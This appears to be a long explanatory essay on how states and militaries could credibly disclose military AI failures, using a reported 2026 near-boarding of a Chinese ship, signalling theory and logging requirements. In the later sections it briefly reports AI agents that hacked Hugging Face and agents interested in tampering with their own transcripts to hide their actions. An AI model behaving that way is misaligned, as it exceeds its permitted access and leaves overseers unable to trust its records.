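# How states and militaries could credibly disclose AI safety failures

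## What a military AI failure is and who needs to believe the account of it

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise intelligence, propose targets and assess damage after a strike, and some of these systems fail. A state may want to admit a failure to keep a rival from retaliating, to warn others who use similar technology, or to answer to its own citizens. Others have reason to doubt the admission, because a state that had attacked on purpose could make the same statement. An honest state can make its disclosure more credible through records made before anyone had a motive to alter them, agreed channels for early notice, outside investigators, evidence that a rival can check, and actions by which a deceiver would lose too much. Most experience with these methods comes from arms control and from accidents with older weapons, because governments have said little in public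 about failures of their military AI.

### The Chinese ship

CNN made one such failure public on 18 September 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

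The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. According to Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's findings, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not catch the mistake, used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. It looked like any other report, and commanders treated it as accurate. They planned an interception, aircraft took off and a boarding team got ready. Officials looked harder at the report only at that point, found that a chatbot had supplied its central claim, and stopped the operation. The ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to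 The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

All of this rests on four anonymous sources, according to a CNN passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). All four described the plan to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other, said that aircraft were in the air. The most quoted words, that the intelligence was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", come from a single source, and the second phrase is that person's judgement of what might have followed. The Maritime Executive gave a lower estimate, that a completed boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident and could have led to something wider in the wrong circumstances. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, or whether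 the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

Nobody in the US government filled these gaps when the story broke. Schuler reported that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to the AFP story published by The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

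Chinese state media covered the story within hours, in more than one tone. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), published for domestic readers by the state-run, Chinese-language Global Times (环球时报), described the ship as one the Americans had nearly framed. It also repeated a suspicion from social media that the US military was blaming AI for existing weaknesses in its intelligence analysis. It recalled two errors that predate chatbots: the false intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and the bombing of the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. A short item in 羊城晚报, *最新爆料！美军险因AI军情报告冲上中国船只* (2026), credited to the website of the state broadcaster CCTV, carried a hashtag to the effect that AI had nearly fooled the US military.

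The English-language Global Times instead argued for cooperation. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted two Chinese experts and no foreign ministry official. Shen Yi of Fudan University called cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement of crisis management and said it need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended checking claims against several sources, a long-standing intelligence practice. The argument for cooperation was timely because President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September. These few articles are weak evidence of official policy, but they show two possible responses to an American admission, mockery and an offer to talk.

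The story also changed as other outlets retold it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credited a Special Operations Command analyst with discovering the problem, whereas CNN credited officials who reviewed that analyst's work. 环球时报 reported that the supposed weapons parts were on their way to Iran, but CNN, as The Straits Times noted, gave no destination. The first change makes the workforce look as if it checks itself, and the second makes boarding the ship look less reckless, because Iran was at war with the United States. Without an official account, readers had little means of choosing between versions.

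Washington could have told Beijing in the spring, or told everyone, but it is not obvious what the statement would have needed to include for Beijing to believe it. If CNN's sources are right, "A chatbot misread the manifest and we stopped in time" would have been true. But a government that had planned a boarding for other reasons and then lost its nerve might say the same thing.

### What the terms mean

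Military AI means the AI systems that armed forces or their intelligence services use, from chatbots that help analysts to weapons that select targets. The ship case is near the chatbot end of that range. Such tools are easy to overlook when people worry about autonomous weapons, but in that case one analyst's text tool led to aircraft being launched. Maven, which the company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, is closer to the weapons end. It generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses strike damage, according to Defense One (2026), a US defence news site.

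An AI safety failure occurs when an AI system behaves in a way its operators did not intend and causes harm or a real chance of harm. A near miss is a failure that someone caught, or that ended by luck, before it did harm. The AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses a similar division. In the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), software sorts news stories into incidents, where the use of an AI system contributed to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The Chinese ship would count as a hazard. Governments have unusual freedom over whether to disclose near misses, because there is no wreckage and no one has died, so silence may well succeed. Warnings about near misses also do the most good, because the fault is still there and the next analyst could encounter it. The Maritime Executive reports that, according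 to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before.

A disclosure is any deliberate statement by a state, private or public, that such a failure happened. CNN's story was not a disclosure, because the facts came out through people who did not speak for the government. A notification is the first short disclosure of a failure to another state, sent before anyone knows the causes. The state that reports a failure is the discloser, and the state or public that must decide whether to believe it is the recipient.

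Two older terms come from arms control. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed or voluntary step, such as a hotline or an exchange of information, meant to reduce the risk of war by misunderstanding. Verification means that others check whether a state's statement is true or whether the state is keeping an agreement. A hotline delivers a statement quickly but gives no one grounds to trust it, because it can carry a false message as easily as an honest one. Verification provides those grounds, but it takes longer and requires the discloser to give others some access.

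### Four causes that look alike from outside

When an aircraft approaches the wrong ship or a missile hits the wrong building, the cause may be a malfunction, an operator's error, enemy interference or a deliberate act. Each cause would leave traces in different records.

| Cause | What happens | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The system gives a wrong output in normal use, on genuine data | The inputs, the version of the model, and a re-run that repeats the error |
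| Operator's error | A person misuses the system, skips a check or trusts the output too far | Logs of who opened and approved what; the rules in force that day |
| Enemy interference | An adversary plants false data, jams sensors or breaks into the software | Traces of intrusion; differences between stored data and the originals |
| Deliberate act | The state meant to do it and blames the machine afterwards | Orders and plans that date from before the event |

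The definition of an AI safety failure clearly covers the first cause. It also covers enemy interference, because the operators did not intend what the system then did, although a state that names this cause is accusing someone else as well as admitting a weakness. An operator's error counts only if the system also misbehaved. A deliberate act, the possibility a rival fears most, never counts.

Real cases mix these causes. The chatbot's answer about the ship was a malfunction. The analyst's failure to check it was an operator's error, made in an organisation that, according to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting, had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The malfunction and the operator's error may also be linked. Another Defense One article (2026) described research from the Wharton business school in which people who used chatbots spent less and less time checking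 the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". If they are right, a state that blames only the analyst or only the software leaves out part of the cause.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an enemy was involved in the ship episode. But the chatbot drew partly on open sources, and anyone can publish a false shipping record. A third country that wanted a clash between the United States and China could have tried to provoke one this way. An outsider could not rule this out without seeing the sources the chatbot used.

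A worse case from the same war shows how long the confusion can last. On 28 February 2026, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* put the deaths at more than 170, most of them students, and cited a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Critics concluded that reliance on AI had caused targeting errors, and on 18 March the OECD monitor's software filed an article about a fatal error of this kind as an AI incident.

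Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign gave a different account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and had also missed public information about the school or not added it to the targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. On that account, the fault was the missing connection between the two systems rather than a failure to notice the changes.

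It remains hard to say whether AI played a part. Maven searches military databases for possible targets, so it could identify a target from a stale entry while working exactly as designed. It is also unknown whether a person verified the target. Air Force Times reported that this was the central question for those inquiring into the strike, and that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

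Outsiders have trouble with such cases because the physical event is the same whatever caused it, and the state under suspicion holds the records that would separate the causes, which are usually classified. In the ship case, the analyst also used AI to put the answer into the standard format, which removed the visible signs of where it came from, even for commanders inside the system. Considering which explanation suits the discloser doesn't help either, because that varies. Blaming the machine protects the officers who trusted it, as the Chinese internet users suspected, while blaming the officers protects a technology that the Pentagon has invested in heavily and means to use much more.

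### Who has to believe the account

The state affected by a failure mainly wants to know about intent. If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have had to decide within hours whether it was a mistake or a policy. After a near miss, Beijing has more time and would ask whether the same tool is still in use and whether other Chinese ships are on a list. An honest answer would also reveal that US intelligence had collected signals about the ship's manifest, which is one reason for Washington to hesitate.

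Rivals with no part in the event read the same statement to judge their own safety, since a system that misreads Chinese cargo may misread theirs. They also look for ways to exploit the system, because an exact description of how it failed hints at how to make it fail again.

Allied governments that receive American intelligence or send ships alongside the US Navy need to know whether earlier reports came from the same chatbot and whether anyone has gone back to check them. They more or less trust the discloser's intentions, so their doubts are about its competence.

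The public at home and its legislators want to know who was responsible and whether the policy behind the failure is sound. In the American case, they can ask about the AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A memo announcing the strategy, which The Jerusalem Post quotes via CNN, describes giving leading AI models to three million civilian and military personnel at all classification levels. A voter may accept that one analyst made a mistake and still ask how many others have the same tool and no common rule for checking it.

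The people in the community that was harmed have the strongest claim to an account and usually the least power to demand one. After Minab, parents would want to know who fired, why the school was on a target list, who will answer for it and what the state will do for the survivors. Whether a language model or a database caused the failure may matter less to them than whether anyone admits it. They also have the most reason to suspect that blaming the AI is a way to avoid holding any person responsible.

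An explanation that calms one of these recipients can alarm another. If Washington had told Beijing that a chatbot caused the incident, it would have reassured Beijing somewhat about American intent, but it would also have told Americans that their forces nearly boarded a foreign ship because of something a chatbot made up. Telling each audience only the part that suits it is dangerous, because recipients compare versions, and a discrepancy between two official accounts looks like a lie even when both are true.

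A state that wants all of these audiences to believe it has to start before anything goes wrong. It needs to understand why people doubt honest admissions, keep records of failures, and decide in advance which failures its officers must report. A US audit of the Pentagon's AI oversight is relevant here. After a failure, the state notifies the rival first, perhaps over the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, and its public statement needs to match that notice. Somebody then has to investigate, and the choice of investigator affects who will accept the findings. Rivals may ask to inspect the system or see technical evidence, which the state must supply without handing over the system. Where evidence falls short, the state can support its account by making a sacrifice, such as withdrawing the tool from service. Finally, the recipient has to judge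 the statement.

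## Why an honest admission is doubted

A state with something to hide could make the same admission as an honest one, so the recipient usually starts by asking what the discloser would gain from being believed.

### What a recipient may suspect

When people have died, the main suspicion is that the state admitting the failure acted on purpose. An attacker that blames its software may escape retaliation and keep whatever the attack achieved. Similar explanations were doubted before AI. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States blamed a targeting error, and China called the explanation unconvincing. AI makes the excuse easier to offer because nobody can cross-examine a model and models are known to make bizarre mistakes.

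A state may also invent or exaggerate a weakness. If a rival believes that an air-defence system confuses decoys with missiles, it may put off building better missiles, or plan its attack along a route that the system in fact covers well. This deception is better suited to a private message, because allies and other enemies also hear a public statement.

A government that admits a frightening failure may also urge everyone to slow down. It would gain an advantage if its rival slowed down and it did not, so the rival may be right to distrust the advice even if the failure is real.

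At home, people are more likely to suspect officials of shifting blame to a supplier. If officials say the contractor's model malfunctioned, the officers who approved its use and the people who wrote the rules for it avoid blame. Suppliers have their own reasons to dispute this, which at least gives outsiders a second account.

Intelligence services would recognize that a disclosure can also be used to draw out a rival's secrets. Suppose a state reports that its drone strayed over a border and asks what the other side saw. The answer shows how good the other side's radar is. Answering even an innocent question like "has your system ever done this?" can reveal which systems the rival has and how it tests them. The cautious response is to say nothing, which leaves even an honest warning unanswered.

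Admitting a small failure to hide a large one is the hardest trick to detect, because every sentence of the admission can be true. A government could admit to one analyst's bad query and leave out fifty other reports that came from the same tool. An American admission about the Chinese ship would have raised this suspicion, since CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

No single proof would settle all of these doubts. Evidence that the software really malfunctioned would help show that the state did not disguise an attack or invent a weakness. It would not show whether the state is slowing down too, or how many other failures it has kept secret.

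### The accusations of 2026

In 2026, Americans and Chinese accused each other of using talk about AI safety as a weapon. The disputed warnings came from companies and campaigners and were mostly about civilian AI, so the quarrel is an indirect guide to how either government would treat a military admission. But such an admission would raise much the same suspicions.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development so that safety work could keep up. Amodei also urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). In an editorial, the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Its news article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial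 interests* (2026) attributed the warning to business rivalry. In a milder response, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering" would disrupt the global governance of AI, as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

Amodei's essay contained both a warning and a demand that would have greatly disadvantaged China. A reader in Beijing could hardly accept the warning without seeming to accept the demand. A military that discloses a failure can avoid at least this problem by leaving requests out of its admission.

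American critics of the warnings suspected China instead. Reuters' *Trump says there is a 'sick conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026) quotes a 14 September post in which President Donald Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it. He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a 'conspiracy'* (2026). Siegel's *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (2026) collected other examples. Elon Musk called a former Anthropic employee's viral resignation post a "psy-op" (psychological operation), and the White House adviser David Sacks took the absence of similar campaigners in China as a sign that the American campaign was manufactured.

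Each side could cite real evidence. On 10 June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reported that the company had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One had produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. On the same day, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold a story from the American magazine Wired about a covertly funded campaign to promote AI and stoke fear of China. The group behind the campaign had links to a political fund whose donors included a co-founder of OpenAI. Neither finding shows that the people who warned about AI or about China were insincere.

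Siegel gives a precedent from the Cold War. In 1982, President Ronald Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement for a freeze on nuclear weapons. A Soviet-backed body did fund some Western peace groups, but that fact had grown into a false claim about the motives of the whole movement. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the committee had concluded that Soviet agents had no significant influence on the movement.

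Sincerity may be hard to recognise from abroad. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes explaining Amodei's views to a Chinese acquaintance who worked near the AI industry and travelled widely. The acquaintance found it almost implausible that someone would support export controls simply because they believed in democracy and in powerful AI. Zhang argues that political analysts in Beijing explain Americans' actions through balance sheets and polls, and so miss how strongly some Americans believe what they say. This is one writer's reading of a large and varied group. If it is right, readers would suspect another motive when an American officer admits a failure out of duty.

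One Chinese commentary did suggest what might persuade its readers. On 30 August, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV argued, in Siegel's summary, that American efforts to restrain dangerous capabilities abroad would not seem sincere while American firms escaped real scrutiny at home. The complaint is partly a debating point, but such scrutiny would also be evidence of sincerity, because a government that did not believe its own warning would be reluctant to impose it.

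### How little the words can do

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure how much a statement is worth. The following numbers are illustrative. A missile has hit a ship, and the recipient puts the chance of an accident at 50%. After a real accident, the state responsible would say "it was an accident" 90% of the time. After a deliberate attack it would say so 80% of the time, because the lie is useful. When the recipient hears the statement, the chance of an accident becomes

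(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 53%.

The statement raises the recipient's estimate of the chance of an accident by only three points. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two rates, and in this example an honest state makes the statement 90% of the time and an attacker 80%. Silence would have changed the estimate more, lowering it to 33%, because an honest state is silent 10% of the time and an attacker 20%. An attacker therefore also has a good reason to claim an accident.

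Now suppose the state lets outsiders re-run the system on its stored inputs, and the error appears again. An honest state could manage this 60% of the time, since logs go missing and some inputs are too secret to show. An attacker could stage it 10% of the time. If the chance of an accident again starts at 50%, it rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or 86%.

By the same arithmetic, an honest state is less likely to be believed if it has lost its logs. If the recipient expected a re-run and none came, its estimate of the chance of an accident falls to 31%. A hostile rival can also remain unconvinced by evidence that satisfies an ally. If it initially gave an accident only a 10% chance, it would move to 11% on hearing the statement and to 40% after a successful re-run, so it would still think an attack was more likely than not.

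The attacker's 80% comes from its interests: it wants belief, and the words are free. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey. In their model, a sender who knows a fact sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. When the two want different actions, the sender does not reveal the exact fact. It divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it in a corrigendum; the theorem itself is correct.)

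Suppose, for example, that a failure's severity can be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and that the discloser always wants the recipient to think it one point milder than it was. If the recipient took exact figures at face value, the discloser would understate them, and the recipient would soon stop believing them. Assume also that each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the recipient's estimate and the one that side wants. Then the most informative system the recipient can believe has only two reports, "minor" for severity below 7 and "serious" for severity above 7.

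The boundary falls at 7 because a discloser with a failure of exactly 7 wants the recipient to believe it is a 6. That is halfway between 3.5, the average of the minor failures, and 8.5, the average of the serious ones, so this discloser has no reason to prefer either word. If the discloser wanted to understate the severity by 2.5 points or more, no message would carry any information.

Crawford and Sobel also found that talk is, in one sense, more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Rivals disagree about much, but neither normally wants a war that starts by mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a related argument just after Washington proposed the AI incident channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports Sun's view that the channel can start without strategic trust and needs only an acknowledgement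 of shared vulnerabilities. On this reasoning, "that missile is not the start of an attack" is more likely to be believed than "our missiles are unreliable", because a rival could more easily exploit the discloser's interest in the second claim.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives another reason not to dismiss what adversaries tell each other. In Trager's model, a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm. In practice, states that feel threatened find new allies, build arms or strike first. A statement that may provoke such responses is risky to make, so the recipient learns something from it. An admission could work in the same way if the likely reaction would hurt a state that was lying. A state that calls its own targeting system untrustworthy should expect others to demand that it stop using the system, and a state that plans to use it again would want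 to avoid that demand.

### Proof that a deceiver would not pay for

A deceiver stops imitating an honest state when it loses more by imitating than it gains. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed this idea for employers who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones. In its example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer and each worker in the other is worth 2. Education does not make either group more productive, but an amount y of it costs the weaker workers y and the stronger workers only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else.

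A weaker worker would gain 1 in pay by reaching the education threshold, so any threshold above 1 would cost that worker more than the gain. Education costs a stronger worker half as much, so any threshold below 2 is worth reaching. A threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated workers are better is correct. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer could learn nothing from their diplomas.

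Proof can be wasteful even when it works. In Spence's model, an employer who couldn't use education as a signal of ability would pay everyone the average wage. If more than half of the workers belong to the stronger group, the stronger workers are better off with that average than with a higher wage minus the cost of education. By analogy, if most states that report accidents are telling the truth, a habit of demanding expensive proof may do those states more harm than good.

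A rival can also tell an honest state from a deceiver when the honest state gains more from being believed. In an illustrative case, an honest state gains 10 if its rival believes it, and a deceiver gains 4, perhaps because its next attack will soon expose the lie. Either would lose 6 by providing a certain form of proof. The honest state provides it because it still comes out 4 ahead, while the deceiver does not because it would end up 2 behind. The rival can therefore believe any state that provides the proof. The same reasoning holds if the loss from providing proof is anywhere between 4 and 10.

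Requiring a sacrifice from a state that claims an accident does not show that the state is honest if a deceiver would gain more from being believed. A state that attacked on purpose may gain more than one that had a real accident, because being believed lets it escape punishment, keep what it took and perhaps use the excuse again. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to the deceiver and 4 to the honest state. If the required sacrifice is worth 6, only the deceiver will make it, and a recipient who treats the sacrifice as a sign of honesty will believe the wrong state. If it is worth less than 4, both will make it. No sacrifice that is the same for both states will therefore single out the honest one.

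The remedy is to offer proof that hurts a deceiver more than an honest state, which was Spence's original condition. Suppose that opening the logs does 3 units of harm to an honest state, through embarrassment and the loss of minor secrets, and 12 to a deceiver, because its logs contain the order to fire. On balance, the honest state still gains 1 and the deceiver now loses 2. So a recipient should judge a gesture less by how much it hurts the state making it than by how much more it would have hurt a liar. States can create this difference in several ways, some by spending in advance and some by risking a later penalty.

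The political scientist Robert Jervis had drawn a similar distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an account of his work, describes signals as what a state can send "on the cheap" and indices as behaviour that is hard to fake because it is too costly or too much a part of the state. Spence borrowed both terms but changed their meanings somewhat. In *Job Market Signaling*, a signal is anything a person can change, even at great expense, and an index is something the person can't control, such as age.

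In Jervis's terms, the statement "it was an accident" is a signal, while the condition of the discloser's forces at the time is closer to an index. A government planning a strike would normally fuel its aircraft, disperse its ships and warn its commanders to expect a reply, and a rival can look for these preparations with its own satellites. If it finds none, that supports the claim of an accident. This evidence becomes weaker once governments know that rivals rely on it, because an attacker could leave its other forces idle on purpose.

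Andrew Kydd applied costly signals to the problem of reassurance, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Promises can't prove this, because an exploiter would make the same ones. A trustworthy state can distinguish itself by making a concession that leaves it somewhat vulnerable. The concession must be large enough that an exploiter would refuse to make it, but small enough that the state could survive if its rival turned out to be an exploiter. Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War, when Soviet concessions changed Western minds despite deep initial mistrust, after decades of friendly declarations had failed to do so.

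Spence's job applicants enter the market so rarely that they have no reason to build a reputation for honesty, so employers have to rely on costly signals instead. States deal with each other for generations, so a government that had reported several failures accurately might need less proof for the next one. Hardly any government has begun to build such a record in public for military AI.

### Admissions that hurt the speaker

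An embarrassing admission can still need corroboration, even though few people invent things that make them look bad. As an exception to the rule against hearsay, American courts admit an absent person's statement if it was so damaging that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. But if the statement is a confession offered in a criminal case, the courts also require corroboration.

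OpenAI provided something close to a test in July 2026, when it announced that two of its models had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Chinese state media reported the failure as fact. In the Global Times, Chen, Tao and Chen (2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*) used the incident to praise Chinese technology, because Hugging Face had analysed the attack with a Chinese model. A newspaper of China's science ministry covered it in neutral, technical language, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*.

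Chinese readers had more to go on than OpenAI's word, which weakens this apparent success as evidence for admissions against interest. Hugging Face, the victim, had itself disclosed the attack. On 26 August, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation, with a Chinese translation. The story was also welcome in China. The news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", though ChinaTalk judged that it had mostly helped to work out afterwards what had happened. The case doesn't show how Beijing would treat a Pentagon admission that no victim confirmed and that brought China no credit.

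Believing the facts did not lead to trust in American motives either. The CCTV-affiliated account published its attack on Anthropic four days after the investigation came out. ChinaTalk quotes the account's call to distinguish genuine threats to safety from mere technological competition. A recipient can accept that a failure happened and still reject everything the discloser concludes from it.

Whether an admission goes against a state's interest depends on what people would otherwise believe. Disclosing a near miss that nobody knows about harms the state. But if a missile has just sunk a ship, the alternative explanation is an act of war, and incompetence is much less damaging to admit. A government that fired on purpose would therefore gladly claim it was an accident. Some Chinese internet users thought even the embarrassing story of the Chinese ship was an excuse.

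Detail is becoming weaker evidence that a disclosure is honest. Inventing a long technical account used to take experts and time. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, warned after the Hugging Face attack that AI can now easily produce a jargon-filled analysis that only looks professional. Zhou wanted disclosures to separate confirmed facts from speculation and claims that still lack evidence.

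An honest discloser can also be wrong. ChinaTalk reports that METR found at least a fifth of OpenAI's agents had shown interest in tampering with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. A government that trusted such transcripts could pass on a false account in good faith, and a recipient who later found the error would probably call the account a lie.

### When silence looks like guilt

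An argument from 1981 suggests that saying nothing should not look safer than making an admission, even when admissions are hard to believe. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two families. In one, called cheap talk, a speaker can say anything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the other in separate papers, which assume that a speaker can withhold a fact but cannot fake it.

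Suppose a drone has fired on a fishing boat, and everyone knows that the state responsible has a log of the event. The log shows how far the state was at fault, from 1 (barely) to 5 (entirely), and each level is equally likely. The state can publish the log or withhold it, but cannot alter it. If states at every level withheld their logs, recipients would assume the average, 3, so a state at level 1 or 2 would do better to publish. Once recipients expect that, they take silence to mean 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4, so a state at level 3 publishes too. Silence then means 4 or 5, which gives a state at level 4 reason to publish. Only a state at level 5 gains nothing by publishing, so recipients can safely assume that any state withholding its log is at level 5. Economists call this process unravelling.

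Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that disclosure can stop halfway when investors cannot tell whether a silent company manager has bad news or no news. In the drone case, suppose there is an even chance that the log never existed. Recipients who work through the possibilities will then take silence to mean a fault of about 3.4. States at levels 1 to 3 still publish, but those at 4 and 5 stay silent because they would rather be rated 3.4. States that really have no log are rated slightly worse as a result, since recipients would rate them at 3 if no other states were hiding their logs.

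Outsiders are even less certain about near misses, because they do not know whether anything happened. If one state in five has a near miss in a given year, and half of those states report it, the chance that a silent state is hiding one is only 11%. Nobody will press a government for an explanation when the odds are that low. Until CNN's story appeared, China had no reason to find US silence about the ship suspicious.

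The 1981 argument also assumes that publishing a record does not harm the state that publishes it. A military log can reveal what a sensor picks up or whose communications a state intercepts, so an innocent government may withhold a record that would clear it. Its rival cannot easily tell this caution from guilt. The excuse that no record exists is easier to deal with, because a state can declare before any incident which records its forces keep.

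## Recording failures and fixing in advance which must be reported

A declaration about records helps only if the records exist when a failure occurs and contain enough detail to reconstruct it. A state cannot disclose a failure its forces never noticed, and it will struggle to prove one they noticed but did not record.

### What a failure record has to hold

To show Beijing that a chatbot had misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, Washington would first need to know exactly which model answered the analyst, and what settings and standing instructions it had. Suppliers replace models so often that a re-run a few months later might use a different model and give the right answer, which would make a true account look false. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy makes this more likely because it requires the department to adopt frontier models (the most capable ones) within 30 days of release,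 as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

Even the same version of a model may not repeat its mistake, because chatbots usually generate text partly at random. If a model misreads a certain manifest 3 times in 100, ten re-runs will all be correct about 74% of the time. A hundred re-runs would show the error at least once about 95% of the time, so investigators should repeat the question many times and report how often the model gets it wrong.

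The record also needs to include the inputs, both the analyst's question and every document the chatbot drew on, saved as they stood that day. Web pages change, so investigators could check for a planted shipping record only if they had saved copies. The outputs should be recorded in full, before anyone edits them. In the ship case, these are the chatbot's first answer and the report made from it.

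A useful log also records who read the answer, what they checked it against and who approved each step. It needs time stamps from a clock that none of them could change. It is hardest to record who relied on the result, because people soon pass it on in emails and briefings, outside the program that produced it. But a headquarters that doesn't know who received a false report cannot withdraw it, or tell another state how far the error spread.

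Recordings can also correct honest mistakes in participants' memories. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists a wrong identification by Aegis among the causes. But the official US investigation, which had the ship's data tapes, found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Without the tapes, more of the blame might have been placed on Aegis.

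An AI system that acts on its own needs a log it cannot edit, since some of OpenAI's agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. The state can also deposit a digital fingerprint of each log, which later shows whether anyone altered it. Thorough logs are a state's best means of clearing itself if it is accused. The main argument against them is that they gather intelligence sources, methods and mistakes in one place, where a spy could steal them all at once, so the state needs to guard them closely.

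### Why near misses go unrecorded

Near misses are easier to leave unreported than crashes, which leave wreckage that somebody has to explain. An analyst who notices that a chatbot's answer makes no sense may delete it and ask again. This takes a minute and feels like ordinary work, so nobody else learns that the tool makes this error.

Analysts who recognise a near miss still have reasons not to report it. A report may start an inquiry into their own carelessness, or lead to their unit losing a tool it likes. They may also be unsure whether the near miss counts as reportable. Shoker and colleagues describe a 2023 workshop at which people from AI companies, government and universities could not settle which model behaviours and misuses would qualify as an "incident".

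Military safety rules tend to classify incidents by the harm they cause. The US Air Force sorts mishaps into five classes, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025). Class E covers damage below $25,000. Class A covers damage of $2.5 million or more, a destroyed aircraft, a death or a permanent total disability. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship damaged nothing, so it would have no class. The Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) does require all personnel to report hazards, but it sorts them into aviation, ground, space and weapons. A chatbot's false answer fits none of these categories well.

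Armed forces do record harmless faults when they consider the stakes high enough. Under the same instruction, supervisors must report certain faults in nuclear weapon systems even if they cause no damage or injury. These reports are code-named Dull Sword, and more serious events are called Bent Spear and Broken Arrow. Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, also logs every unintentional discharge of a small weapon to look for trends. An armed force could likewise begin by logging every false AI answer that reaches a second person.

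### What the 2026 audit found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, provides some evidence on whether the Pentagon would notice its AI failures. Its audit *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy.

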